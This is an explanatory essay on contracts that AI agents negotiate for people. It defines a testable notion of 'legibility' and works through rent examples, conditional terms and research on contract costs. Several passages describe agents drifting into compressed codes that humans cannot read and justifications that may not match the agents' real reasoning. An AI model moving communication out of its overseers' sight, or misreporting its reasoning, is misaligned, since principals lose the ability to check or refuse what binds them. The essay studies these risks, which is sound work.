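# Agreements negotiated by AI agents: why the people they bind should be able to understand them

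## How software agents make agreements for people

An AI agent is a software system that takes an instruction from a person and then acts on it with little supervision, for example by searching, writing messages, filling in forms and making purchases. Some agents also bargain. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) list negotiation, search and communication among the tasks that such systems can carry out in digital markets. When an agent bargains with another agent or with a human, the resulting deal may bind people who took no part in the talks. It may concern a used bicycle, a salary or a shop lease, and some day perhaps the obligations of a state. Whether those people need to understand the agreement, and what they lose if they do not, is a question for economics and contract law as well as for the engineers who build the agents.

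Most of the terms used to describe these agreements predate software agents. The principal is the person or body that an agent acts for and that the agreement binds. The counterparty is the other side, which may be a human or an agent with its own principal. The mandate covers what the principal has authorised the agent to accept and when the agent must ask the principal first. Lawyers and economists also use "agent" for human representatives, such as estate agents, but in writing about AI the word nearly always means the software.

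### A bargain over rent

Suppose a shopkeeper wants to rent new premises. She will pay at most €2,100 a month; above that, she would rather stay where she is. The landlord will accept no less than €1,800; below that, he would rather wait for another tenant. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. Their software agents exchange offers and settle on €2,000. The shopkeeper pays €100 less than her limit, and the landlord receives €200 more than his. Their combined gain over their reservation values, €300 a month, is called the surplus.

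The surplus does not depend on the price. At a rent of p euros, the shopkeeper gains 2,100 − p and the landlord gains p − 1,800, which always add up to 300. Between €1,800 and €2,100, both parties do better with a deal than without one, and the price only determines how they split the surplus. This gives each of them a reason to keep their reservation value secret. If the landlord's agent finds out that the shopkeeper would pay up to €2,100, it has little reason to settle for €2,000. Her own agent still needs the number so that it can refuse a rent of €2,150.

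The shopkeeper might also give her agent a false limit. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, connect this with the economist Thomas Schelling's insight that a principal can gain by delegating to someone whose incentives differ from her own. She usually does best with a representative who is less desperate for a deal than she is. A principal can choose a human representative's preferences only within practical limits, but in theory she can set a software agent's freely. Suppose the shopkeeper tells her agent to walk away from anything above €1,900. If the landlord's agent keeps to his true minimum, any deal now leaves her at least €200 of the €300. But the landlord can do the same and tell his agent to refuse anything under €2,000. The two ranges then no longer overlap, so the agents break off and both principals lose a deal that would have suited them.

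Hadfield and Koh raise this "race to the bottom" as a possibility and do not estimate how common it would be. The shopkeeper hears only that the talks failed, so she cannot tell whether there was nothing to gain or whether the two sets of instructions prevented a gain of €300 a month.

### From interview to performance

Before an AI agent negotiates for someone, an AI system interviews her about what she wants, what she would pay and how she would like her agent to behave. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial in which the developer of the Claude models let agents trade its employees' belongings, used interviews of less than ten minutes. That may be enough time to prepare an agent to trade a bicycle. A shopkeeper looking for premises to rent could use ten minutes to give her price limit, the floor space she needs and the streets she would consider. She will probably not mention who pays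 when the boiler fails or whether she may sublet the back room, because nobody has asked about these matters and she may never have thought about them.

A longer interview would help only up to a point. As Hadfield and Koh argue, nobody can write a contract that covers every eventuality, and for the same reason nobody can say in advance how they would choose among options that differ in many ways. The agent has to guess the rest. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later trial with books, an agent that had chatted for five minutes with the person it represented ranked pairs of books as that person did 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

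The answers then become a written mandate. In Project Deal, they shaped each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before anything else. The shopkeeper's mandate might read "rent up to €2,100, at least 60 square metres, near the station, stay polite". This is the first point at which she could check the process, and doing so takes little effort because the text is short and concerns her own wishes. Reading it will show her whether the system misunderstood her, but not what the landlord's agent will ask for. A correct mandate also does not guarantee that the agent will pursue it, because developers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Hadfield and Koh conclude that even if agents are optimisers, nobody can be sure what they are optimising.

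The agents then exchange offers. The landlord's agent opens at €2,250, the shopkeeper's agent answers with €1,850, and they work towards each other. If rent were the only issue, the record would be a column of figures that anyone could follow. But agents built on language models write to each other in ordinary sentences and can bring in any other term, such as a longer lease in return for a lower rent. The shopkeeper could read along and step in if the agents move towards something she dislikes. In Project Deal, however, Anthropic allowed no human intervention once trading had begun, and the agents neither consulted their people during the bidding nor asked them to approve a deal. The company adds in a footnote that agents in the real world should not work this way.

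Bargaining ends when one agent accepts the other's offer. The most valuable time to review the terms is just before acceptance, when they are complete and the principal can still refuse them. If the mandate reserves the final decision for her, the agent brings her the text and she approves or rejects it. Approving a negotiated text before it binds is called ratification. If the mandate lets the agent accept alone, the acceptance may commit her at once, subject to the legal rules on when a machine's act counts as its user's.

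The parties then carry out the deal. The landlord hands over the keys and the shopkeeper pays her first month's rent. She can still read the lease, but only to find out what she has already agreed to. If she does not read it, she will learn of each term when it begins to matter, and may not discover a clause about the third year until then.

A principal might pass up all these chances partly because she hired the agent to save herself the trouble. Shahidi and colleagues expect the demand for agents to depend on how users weigh the quality of a decision against the effort it takes, and a user who checks everything saves less effort. Another reason is the volume of what agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.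 These employees build tools to monitor the agents instead.

Anthropic is an extreme case of agent use. By August 2026, its interactive agents were putting in an estimated six hours for every hour its employees worked, though that figure covers all kinds of output, not just agreements. A shopkeeper with one lease to sign has time to read it, and her difficulty will be understanding it. A firm whose agents close hundreds of small deals a day cannot read them all. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes this second situation, an economic layer in which agents transact at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. A remedy that works for the lease, such as asking the principal to read and approve the text, may be useless for the firm.

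### How far practice has come by late 2026

Automated negotiation existed before language models did. The older programs typically bargained over a fixed list of issues, such as price, quantity and delivery date. People drew up the list, set the permitted values for each issue and told the program how much each one mattered, and the program looked for combinations that scored well. The method suits a purchasing department that settles the same few terms with many suppliers. It also protected principals, because a principal who knew the list knew every kind of term an agreement could contain. Agents built on language models can negotiate without such a list, so their principals lose that protection. The agents in Project Deal found partners, made counteroffers and closed deals in ordinary language, with no negotiation protocol set in advance.

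The agents consumers encounter mostly make purchases, and buying at a posted price involves no negotiation. In January 2026 the American retailer Walmart joined with Google to sell its goods through Google's Gemini assistant, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Teams With Google to Promote 'Agent-Led Commerce'* (2026). On 21 October, in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026), Walmart announced Agent Profiles (which let customers authorise particular agents), a gateway that connects those agents to its systems, and new terms for AI agents. The gateway will admit outside assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Muse, according to The Indian Express's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Amazon, by contrast, has tried to limit access to its platform by other companies' shopping agents.

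The Agent Profiles, due in November, amount to a simple mandate. A customer can set a spending limit or require the agent to get her approval for each purchase, and she can withdraw the agent's access at any time. A spending limit works like a reservation value for price: it stops the agent from paying too much, but the agent can still accept any condition on returns or renewals if the total is within the limit. Approval of each purchase is a form of ratification, and how much it protects her depends on what the approval screen shows and whether she reads it.

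An assistant that helps a shopper is also not always her agent in the full sense. Walmart's shopping assistant, Sparky, compares products and takes customers through to checkout. PYMNTS reported that the company began placing advertising in it early in 2026. Sparky helps the shopper, but it belongs to the seller, and a shopper who treats its recommendation as coming from her own representative has misjudged whose interests it serves.

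AI agents have only begun to haggle for consumers. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist describes how the agent Muse found a cheaper plan from the columnist's own internet provider, then asked whether it should call customer service to get the bill lowered. Asking permission before bargaining tells the principal that a negotiation is about to happen, but she still needs another way to learn the outcome.

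The companies that build AI agents have not settled how their agents should behave in negotiations. On 18 October 2026 the Financial Times reported, in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals*, that Anthropic had been consulting law firms. NDTV Profit's summary of the report attributes this to two people familiar with the company's thinking. They said Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome, and was examining "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The agents might one day argue over prices, customer service disputes and pay. Anthropic declined to comment, so the account rests on unnamed sources.

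Two of the reported questions concern the mandate: how often an agent should check back with its principal during a negotiation, and how far it should distrust the other agent without becoming "paranoid", a worry reported by the Swedish site Realtid in *AI ska förhandla din lön*. The company has also considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's instructions. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, gives French readers an everyday example of what is coming, in which a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate the price of a second-hand bicycle and the buyer's agent closes the deal without checking with the buyer first.

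The buyer of a bicycle can at least look at it when it arrives, but the shopkeeper's case is harder. Her agent may check back as often as she asked, then finally report that the landlord has agreed to €2,000 and ask for her approval. She approves because her limit was €2,100. But the price was the one term she already understood. Her agent has also negotiated many other terms that she will have to live with for years, and nothing in the process guarantees that she knows what they are.

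## What it means to understand an agreement

The shopkeeper whose agent has brought her a lease at €2,000 a month may well feel that she understands it, even if she doesn't know what it would cost her to leave after eighteen months. She knows the rent, and nothing puzzled her when she skimmed the rest. Anyone who wants to find out whether she understands the lease should ask her what leaving then would cost and compare her answer with the text.

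### A definition that someone can test

An agreement is legible to a principal if, before it binds her, she can say what she gets and what she owes in each situation that matters, within a stated time, with stated help and to a stated accuracy. For the lease, a tester would list situations, such as the boiler failing in January, the shopkeeper letting the back room to a tailor, or the landlord selling the building. For each one, the shopkeeper has to say what she pays, what she may do and what the landlord must do. Suppose there are twenty questions, and she has two hours, the text of the lease and a friend on the telephone who once rented a shop. If the pass mark is eighteen, the lease is legible to her on those terms only if she gets at least eighteen right.

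The questions are about situations rather than clauses because a contract's effect lies in what the parties end up doing under it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) treat a contract as a condition C on the whole course of events, equal to 1 if the parties kept the contract and 0 if they broke it. A pair of plans, one for each party, complies if the probability that C equals 1 is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for bad luck. In their test case, a supplier caters for a customer while prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. The AI agents have to infer the contract's worth from how both sides would carry it out, because the text alone does not show it. Legibility requires somewhat less, since the shopkeeper does not have to put a value on the whole lease.

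Some questions have no answer in the text of an agreement. According to Sajja and colleagues, a contract can be incomplete because it permits several courses of action without choosing between them, or because it requires something that events have made impossible. If a shopkeeper's lease does not mention subletting, the right answer is that the lease leaves the matter open, and she is wrong if she confidently replies "yes, I may". Nobody can write a contract for every eventuality, as Hadfield and Koh argue, so legibility can only require that she knows which questions the text leaves open.

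The phrase "each situation that matters" is the part of the definition easiest to abuse. A landlord who set the questions could ask twenty, all about the rent. A fairer method would rank situations by probability multiplied by cost, so that a 2% chance of a €12,000 bill (€240) ranks above a 50% chance of a €100 bill (€50). The list should also include any bill large enough to close the shop, however unlikely.

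To test whether an agreement is legible, someone still has to think of situations to ask about. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), which presents a design for agreements that software enforces, gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match. A travel agent could satisfy every clause and deliver a useless trip. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi suggest that an AI system could search for such cases and show them to the parties before signing. They have not yet built or evaluated this, but it would produce the kind of question that a test of legibility needs.

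### Reader, time, help and accuracy

The same text can be legible to one person but not another, or to the same person on a Sunday afternoon but not in the ten minutes before a deadline. A large experiment at Google gives some idea of how big such differences can be. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) gave 4,563 people short texts from six areas, including law, and asked two multiple-choice questions about each. They randomly assigned participants to read either the original or a version simplified by Google's Gemini model. Some participants could still see the text while they answered, and others could not.

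Participants who had the original text in front of them got 44.3% of the questions right, even though all of them used English as their first or primary language. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 20%. If participants guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew about 30% of the answers. A pass mark of 90% is therefore demanding, and a pass mark of 40% would certify texts that most readers had largely failed to follow.

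Taking the text away lowered scores by up to about nine percentage points. This matters for a lease because some terms require the tenant to act long after she has read it. She may pass a test with the lease in front of her and still miss the date by which she has to give notice. The researchers also excluded anyone with an education in the subject of the texts, who might have answered from prior knowledge. For the same reason, testing property lawyers would reveal little about what shopkeepers understand.

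Unlike the shopkeeper, a firm whose agents close hundreds of small deals a day does not have time to read them all. At ten minutes each, reading one day's 300 deals would take fifty hours, even if every deal were easy to understand. The firm could still apply the test to the template its agents work from, provided that the agents cannot depart from it.

Almost any agreement becomes legible with enough help, because a solicitor can tell the shopkeeper the answers and she can repeat them. The definition allows this, since people have always relied on advisers and an answer she gets from one is still hers. But her understanding is then only as good as the adviser's, and she has to pay for the advice. Her agent saved her €100 a month compared with her limit, or €3,600 over three years. If the advice costs €1,500, it uses up more than 40% of that saving.

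A percentage is also too crude a measure of accuracy. Suppose she answers nineteen of the twenty questions correctly but misses the one about leaving early, which costs six months' rent, or €12,000. She has scored 95% despite misunderstanding the most expensive term in the lease. A sensible standard would also limit the size of any single error, for instance to one month's rent.

For a one-off agreement, the tester has to question the actual principal, but for a text that thousands of people sign, she can question a sample of similar readers instead of every customer. In pilot studies, Guidroz and colleagues found many written answers too brief to use, so they switched to multiple choice, which has the drawback of showing readers possibilities they might not have thought of. A principal with her own money at stake would probably write more than a survey participant in a hurry.

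### What legibility is easily mistaken for

Readable wording is the most common substitute for understanding. Formulas such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade level score a text on features like sentence length and syllable counts, and Guidroz and colleagues criticise them for missing what makes a text hard to understand. "Either of us may end this lease if the other behaves unreasonably" would score well, but the shopkeeper could not say when she may leave. Better rewriting helps a little. Gemini's simplified versions raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%, and by 3.5 percentage points for the legal texts. Readers' confidence also rose, including on the legal texts, though more than half of all answers were still wrong.

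Consumer law has a test of plain and intelligible terms, and the plain-language movement asks for more than short words. The international standard on plain language dates from 2023. According to the Government of Canada's *The ISO plain language standard*, it requires wording, structure and design clear enough for intended readers to find what they need, understand it and use it. The International Plain Language Federation's *ISO Plain language standard* also lists relevance as a principle, meaning that readers should get what they need. For a contract, using the information comes close to working out what one owes. Legibility adds a fixed time, fixed help and a pass mark, without which nobody can tell whether a particular contract has failed.

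An agreement can be easy to read and still leave someone else to decide what it requires. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two AI players bargain over who will pay for which squares on a board. In one version, a judge model turns their deal into a structured list of squares and payers, and both players must accept the list before it takes effect. In another, the whole conversation is the contract, and the judge rereads it at every turn to decide whether the deal covers the next move. Every sentence may be ordinary English, but what a player owes depends on how the judge later reads it. Wyse and colleagues report that their judge was highly accurate, though a board with sixteen squares leaves less room for dispute than a lease does.

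Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties to a travel contract appoint a similar judge, an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels. A family can say that its hotel will be rated at least 7 out of 10, but not which hotels qualify. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend trying the model on borderline examples first, which would show the family what the term means in practice.

People also use "legibility" to mean an explanation of the agent's reasoning. A meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Under the principle of legibility, users and affected outsiders should be able to follow how an agent reached its decisions, including its plans, its choice of tools and its intermediate steps. A separate principle, auditability, concerns whether someone can reconstruct what the agent did. The distinction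 between reconstructing and understanding is useful for contracts too, but both principles are about the agent's behaviour. The shopkeeper's agent could explain faithfully why it accepted a longer lease in return for a lower rent, and she might still not know what it would cost her to leave. Conversely, in the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, a program checks each action against the contract and never examines the agent's motives, so a family can understand what it is owed without knowing what went on inside the travel agency's software.

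A related worry is that agents will stop using language people can read at all. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), calls this "legibility collapse". Agents that deal with each other repeatedly may drift towards compressed formats simply because these are efficient, and on the open internet no authority is responsible for stopping them. The shorthand that makes coordination between agents efficient also makes it harder for humans to follow, a tension the report credits to 2025 work by Schroeder de Witt.

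Some experimental evidence suggests that agents may stop using language people can easily understand. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents with room for 2,000 characters had no need to depart from English, while some with only 150 developed a systematic code. *GlossoGen* argues that most people would struggle to decode the successful messages without considerable time and context. However, agents under the tight limit failed in most runs, and two agents bargaining over a lease have no such limit to give them a reason to abandon English.

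Whether such shorthand harms the shopkeeper depends on what counts as the agreement. If the agents finish by writing a lease in ordinary language, their private code is a problem for whoever supervises them, but the lease can still be understandable. If the entire exchange is the contract, as in the second version of the board game, the code becomes part of the terms and she cannot pass the test. Reid and colleagues suggest making agents attach a readable justification to their messages, but warn that the justification may not match the agents' actual reasoning. A readable summary of a contract could similarly differ from the text that binds her.

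People usually consult an audit trail when it is too late to refuse the agreement. With a complete record of the negotiation, the shopkeeper could establish in the second year who proposed the exit fee and what her agent got in return, but by then she would already owe the €12,000. Records are valuable in a dispute, but legibility concerns what she knows while she can still refuse. In Project Deal, agents closed trades without bringing them back for approval, so the trades could not have met the definition, however clear the terms or complete the log.

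Publishing an agreement does not make it clearer either. If the landlord posted the lease on his website, the shopkeeper would find it just as hard to understand. Two companies can also fully understand a contract that they keep secret. Disclosure mainly serves people outside the deal, who may need it. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an agreement can serve its parties while harming others, and they suggest additional approval or disclosure for certain contracts.

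Legibility also doesn't depend on whether the shopkeeper could have got better terms. The landlord would have accepted €1,800, but the shopkeeper can understand every effect of the lease at €2,000 without knowing that. Sajja and colleagues calculate how good a contract could be if both sides revealed all their private information, and they treat the result as an upper bound because real negotiators have reasons to withhold some of it. If legibility required the shopkeeper to know how her deal compares with that bound, the landlord would have to reveal the lowest rent he would accept, and almost no agreement would be legible. She can therefore understand a poor agreement or do well out of one she doesn't understand.

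### Hard cases

Some agreements fit on one line and still mislead. In the travel contract of Ciliberto and colleagues, the agency earns its €300 when the following holds:

∀n ∈ {1, 2, 3} ∃h, m : (h, n, m) ∈ booked, and visa = granted

In words, for each of the three nights there is a booking of some hotel h at some price m, and the visa has come through. Three different hotels on three successive nights would satisfy the formula, and the agency could collect its fee, but a family reading it will probably picture one hotel. Translating the formula into English does not expose this gap, because the English has it too, so the family needs to see the three-hotel trip.

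Other short formulas are difficult only because people are bad at arithmetic. Suppose the lease adds 5% a month to any unpaid balance. A tenant who misses one payment of €2,000 and leaves it for two years might add up twenty-four lots of 5% and expect to owe €4,400, but the charges compound, so she owes about €6,450. Many people can't work this out in their heads, but nearly all of them could with a calculator and five minutes, so it would be odd to call the term simply clear or unclear.

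At 500 words a page and 250 words a minute, reading a sixty-page standard-form contract once would take the shopkeeper two hours, which is all the time she had. Guidroz and colleagues shortened their texts after a pilot suggested that long ones can turn a test of comprehension into a search for information, so even their modest scores come from easier conditions than hers. But a standard form has an advantage that her own two-page lease lacks, because other people have signed it and somebody has already worked out what it does. An adviser who knows the form can look for departures from it and answer her twenty questions in perhaps an hour. The contract is then legible to her, but only with that hour of help. This works only if the text really is the standard one. If the landlord's agent has altered a sentence on page 41, what she has learned about the form will mislead her about that sentence,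 so she also needs a reliable way to see what has changed.

An agreement can be legible even when the negotiations behind it are confidential. Bires (2025), in *Facilitating Agreements without Information Disclosure*, describes a technique in which each party gives its secrets to its own language model. The two models talk with full knowledge and report back only a limited part of the conversation. The shopkeeper might tell hers that she cannot survive another bad winter, and the landlord might tell his that he means to sell the building. If the shopkeeper receives a complete lease that she can work through, the lease is legible, even if she does not know what the models discussed. It would not be legible if the models had also settled a term that they did not report.

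Even when AI agents report every term of an agreement, secrecy about the negotiation makes it harder for the people bound by it to judge which terms matter. Suppose a tenant's lease allows a new owner to end it with three months' notice. She can correctly state what that clause does, but she cannot know how likely a sale is, and she may give the possibility little thought.

### Why both sides have to understand

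The last hard case is an agreement that only one side understands. The landlord may let forty shops on the same lease and know, from watching a dozen tenants leave early, that leaving costs €12,000. The shopkeeper believes it costs one month's rent. If she has a one in four chance of leaving early, the clause has an expected cost of €3,000, but she puts it at €500. The €2,500 difference would use up most of the €3,600 she thought her agent had saved her. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a party may propose clauses that are formally consistent and "unexpectedly favourable to itself", so they want the parties to assess the final agreement as a whole.

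Each party's understanding of the lease also matters to the other, so it isn't enough that the landlord understood it. The two of them settled on €2,000 while valuing different things, because the tenant thought the lease would be cheap to leave and the landlord knew it would be expensive. Neither can count on being the informed party next time, since an agent could also add a clause that favours the tenant without the landlord noticing.

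Misunderstanding can also hurt the party who reads the contract correctly. Sajja and colleagues model a sensible party as one that keeps its promises while it sees the other side doing the same, and defends itself once it observes a violation. Suppose the lease makes the landlord responsible for the boiler, but he sincerely believes that repairing it is the tenant's job, so he leaves it broken. The tenant, who has read the lease correctly, sees a breach and withholds rent. The landlord then treats the missing rent as a breach, even though neither of them set out to cheat.

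An agreement is therefore fully legible only if each principal passes the test with the time and help they really have. If a landlord has a legal department and a shopkeeper has one free evening, his lawyers' understanding of the agreement cannot substitute for hers. The pass mark also has to be stricter than it would be for one person. If each of them answers eighteen of the same twenty questions correctly, they may both be right on as few as sixteen, because they may make different mistakes. Both need to understand the exit fee, which is another reason to require correct answers on the questions where a mistake would do the most harm, as well as a good average.

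## Conditional terms: what they gain and what they cost to understand

The shopkeeper pays the €12,000 exit fee only if she leaves early. The fee is a conditional term, or contingency, whose effect depends on a later event. Telling agents to keep such terms out of leases altogether, in response to a case like hers, would rule out some deals that would suit both sides.

### A rent that follows the season

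Suppose a café can pay €3,000 a month in a good season and €1,500 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The landlord needs €1,900 a month on average. No fixed rent would work, because the café can't pay more than €1,500 in a bad season and the landlord won't accept less than €1,900. But a rent of €2,500 in good seasons and €1,500 in bad ones averages €2,000. The landlord gets €100 a month more than he needs, and the café pays €250 less than the €2,250 it could afford on average. Together they gain €350 a month from a deal that would be impossible without the condition.

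The example assumes that the café can't save or borrow. If its owner could put aside €500 a month in good seasons, she could pay a fixed €2,000 all year round, provided a good season came first. A large company that can borrow from a bank therefore gains less from a seasonal rent than a small café does, although the company can more easily afford a lawyer to read the agreement.

Conditions can also help people who disagree about the future. If the landlord expects seven seasons in ten to be good, he values the seasonal lease at €2,200 a month. The owner expects only five in ten to be good, so she thinks it will cost her €2,000 a month. Each likes the deal better than they would if they shared the other's forecast. One of them will turn out to be wrong, but the seasonal lease lets them sign without agreeing on a forecast, while a fixed rent would have forced them to agree on one first.

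### How conditions multiply

The lease has to define "a good season" before the rent can depend on it. The definition might be takings above €20,000 a month. The owner then has a reason to understate her takings, so the landlord's agent asks for audited accounts. Her own agent asks for an exception when roadworks close the street. Both requests are reasonable, but they make the lease longer.

One yes-or-no condition creates two cases, two conditions can create four, and n conditions can create 2ⁿ. Ten conditions can create 1,024 cases, which would take the owner about 34 hours to check at two minutes each. She doesn't have to check them all, because legibility only concerns the situations that matter and most combinations of ten events are very unlikely. But she needs some way to tell which cases she can ignore.

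How hard the terms are to understand depends mostly on whether the conditions affect one another. If each of the ten events adds or subtracts a fixed sum, she can learn ten sums and add up the ones that apply. She can't do that with layered conditions, which trigger or change one another. Suppose a good season raises the rent to €2,500, twelve months at the higher rent make it permanent, and two late payments end the lease. Each term looks ordinary, but together they mean that the café could lose its premises if a bad year follows a good one, because it would owe €2,500 when it can pay only €1,500. Layered conditions also make it easier for a dishonest party to hide a bad term, but this lease could ruin the café even if both agents negotiated in good faith.

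### Why people leave contracts incomplete

Economists call a contract complete if it sets out what each party must do in every possible situation. No real contract does this, partly because adding detail costs money. *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) derives incompleteness from the cost of describing the world and the parties' behaviour, and distinguishes two forms of it. The first is rigidity, where obligations don't vary enough with circumstances, as with a rent that is the same in every season. The second is discretion, where the contract doesn't describe behaviour in enough detail, as with a clause requiring the landlord to keep the building "in good order".

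*Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (2008), a later paper by the same economists, studies parties who deal with each other repeatedly. In its model, the cost of a contract is proportional to its detail, and the parties can choose between one contract that covers future contingencies and a series of contracts for the present. The café and its landlord could agree a new rent every season. Each agreement would be easy to read, but the café owner would have no assurance about next season's rent.

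A clause is worth writing if it is expected to save more than it costs to draft. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a burst pipe closes the café, and that the resulting dispute would cost the parties €3,000 without a clause covering it. Over a three-year lease, the clause saves them about €180 on average. They should leave it out if a lawyer charges €250 to draft it, but include it if drafting costs €5. *AI and the law* (2024) describes the same trade-off for the buyer of a used van. He saves on later disputes by settling details early, but further details save less and cost more to specify, so his contract will probably stay incomplete.

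Typing a clause is the smallest part of the work of writing it. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) also counts the effort of imagining contingencies, designing terms and working out their implications. People reduce this effort by using rules of thumb, which leaves gaps in their contracts.

### Whether cheap drafting would fill the gaps

AI agents could change this calculation. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets partly determine how people organise business. These include the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring whether the other side complies. In "The Coasean Singularity?", Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents may come to perform these kinds of tasks at very low marginal cost. Because an agent's time is cheap, it could start negotiating a summer rental eighteen months ahead and keep many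 negotiations going at once. Shahidi and colleagues regard the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

In *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) concludes that contracts should become more complete if a language model can identify contingencies no human would have thought of and write clauses for them. He bases this on a theoretical paper, *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025), which separates front-end costs from back-end costs. Front-end costs arise before anyone performs the contract and include foreseeing events and drafting terms. Back-end costs arise afterwards, when someone has to produce evidence of a breach.

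In the model, a buyer pays a contractor for work and needs evidence to prove which of many possible actions the contractor took. Corrao and colleagues show that even small front-end costs make the best contract coarse, meaning that it distinguishes only finitely many levels of performance. Back-end costs alone, even large ones, leave the best contract complete. The difference comes from how gains and costs shrink as the distinctions get finer. If the contract treats a range of actions of width t as equivalent, splitting that range brings a gain proportional to t³, because the actions in it are already close to one another. The split also adds a drafting cost proportional to t², because the contract has to tell each action above the split from each one below it. When t is small enough, t³ is much smaller than t², so another split costs more than it gains.

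Suppose, for illustration, that the gain from a split is 10t³ and the cost is 0.5t². The split is then worthwhile only if t is greater than 0.05. If AI cuts the drafting cost by nine tenths, the parties will keep splitting until t reaches 0.005. Their contract will be ten times finer but still incomplete. The model therefore supports the claim that cheaper drafting leads to more detailed contracts, but "perfect" ones would require drafting to cost nothing. Corrao and colleagues also find that the number of distinctions has an upper limit, which doesn't rise with the stakes. This could explain why billion-dollar contracts still rely on phrases such as "best efforts".

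Rinehart himself cautions that computation may set limits, that courts may not accept an agent's logs as proof, and that American rules against practising law without a licence may stop agents from drafting contracts. In the model he relies on, expensive evidence doesn't make contracts less detailed, so his objection about proof holds only if the evidence is worthless in court, however much the parties spend on it.

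A bigger problem is that somebody has to read the extra clauses. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, argues that reading costs matter as much as writing costs. One side can add fifty pages to a contract fairly easily, but the other side will find it quite hard to be sure what they contain. In his model, one party offers an extra clause that may benefit both parties or only the one offering it. The other party can accept it unread, reject it unread, or bear the cost of reading it carefully.

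Suppose a landlord offers such a clause to a café. A sincere clause is worth €3,000 to the café and €1,200 to the landlord. A misleading one costs the café €2,000 and brings the landlord €2,000. Reading the clause carefully costs the café €400, and writing it costs the landlord nothing. If the café always read the clause, the landlord would never mislead it, so reading would waste money, but if it never read, he would always mislead it. In the equilibrium where the café still accepts some clauses, each side varies its choice at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. The landlord's clause is sincere with probability 1 − 400/2,000, or 80%, and the café accepts without reading 60% of the time.

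The café's expected gain in this equilibrium is 0.8 × €3,000 − 0.2 × €2,000 = €2,000. It would have been €3,000 if reading were free, so a reading cost of €400 destroys €1,000 of value. If reading cost more than €1,200, this equilibrium would disappear. The café would then reject every clause, and the landlord would stop offering them. That can also happen at lower reading costs if the café is suspicious enough to begin with. Rasmusen concludes that rational people will turn down offers that are attractive in theory but too complicated. Writing costs in his model mostly just reduce the total gain, so cheap drafting is not enough. An agent that also lowered the cost of reading would help much more, provided its principal could trust what it told her.

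### The price of legibility

Requiring agents to make only deals their principals can understand would rule out some good deals. The surplus lost this way is called the price of legibility. It equals S − S_L, where S is the largest surplus available from any agreement and S_L is the largest available from agreements both principals can understand.

For the café and its landlord, S is €350 a month. Most people can follow a lease with two rents, one for each season, so the price of legibility is zero or close to it. If the two parties could follow only a fixed rent, S_L would be zero and the rule would cost them the full €350. Now suppose the agents add ten conditions to the two-rent lease that raise the surplus to €380 a month but make the lease illegible. The price of legibility is then €30 a month, or €1,080 over three years.

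The price of advice also limits how much the parties can lose by insisting on terms they understand. If €500 of advice would make the complicated lease understandable to both sides, they would lose at most €500, because they could buy the advice and sign. But when a firm closes hundreds of small deals a day, each with a surplus of €2, any human adviser would cost too much, and the firm may have to give up the extra conditions or sign without understanding them.

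This measure makes complicated deals look better than they are because it assumes the parties would accept the best agreement if nobody stopped them. The suspicious café in Rasmusen's model would reject it. The measure also assumes that the agents would find that agreement and keep to it, which experimenters have begun to test.

### Agents in an uncertain kitchen

The catering experiment by Sajja and colleagues, which they call ContractSim, comes close to testing the claim that agents will write more complete contracts. In their framework, a pair of plans, one for each party, complies with a contract if the risk of breaking it is small enough, which in this experiment means at most 5%. The framework easily accommodates contingencies because what counts as keeping the contract can depend on what has happened so far. For example, plans for the café to pay €1,500 would comply with the seasonal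 lease if the payment followed a bad season, but not if it followed a good one. Assessing the two parties' plans together makes sense because one party's performance often depends on the other's. A caterer with little cash, for instance, can't buy ingredients until the customer has paid.

A customer with $200 wants pizza, pasta and soup over five production weeks, with payments in the weeks between. The researchers paired three models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) in all nine combinations and gave them up to 50 rounds to agree. They varied how unpredictable the kitchen was. In the two most uncertain settings, only the caterer knew that mozzarella cost $1 or $3 with equal probability, that anything from half to all of an order might arrive, and that up to two units of each ingredient could spoil every week.

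Gemini 3.6 Flash also translated each finished contract into prices, schedules and up to four optional contingencies, so that the researchers could evaluate it. A contingency might, for example, let the caterer substitute dishes of equal value or carry a shortfall forward to the next delivery, or let the customer deduct money for missing dishes or end the relationship after a breach. When Sajja and colleagues calculated the best possible contracts, those with contingencies left the parties better off at the same level of reliability. The difference is roughly how much two perfect negotiators would lose if conditional terms were banned.

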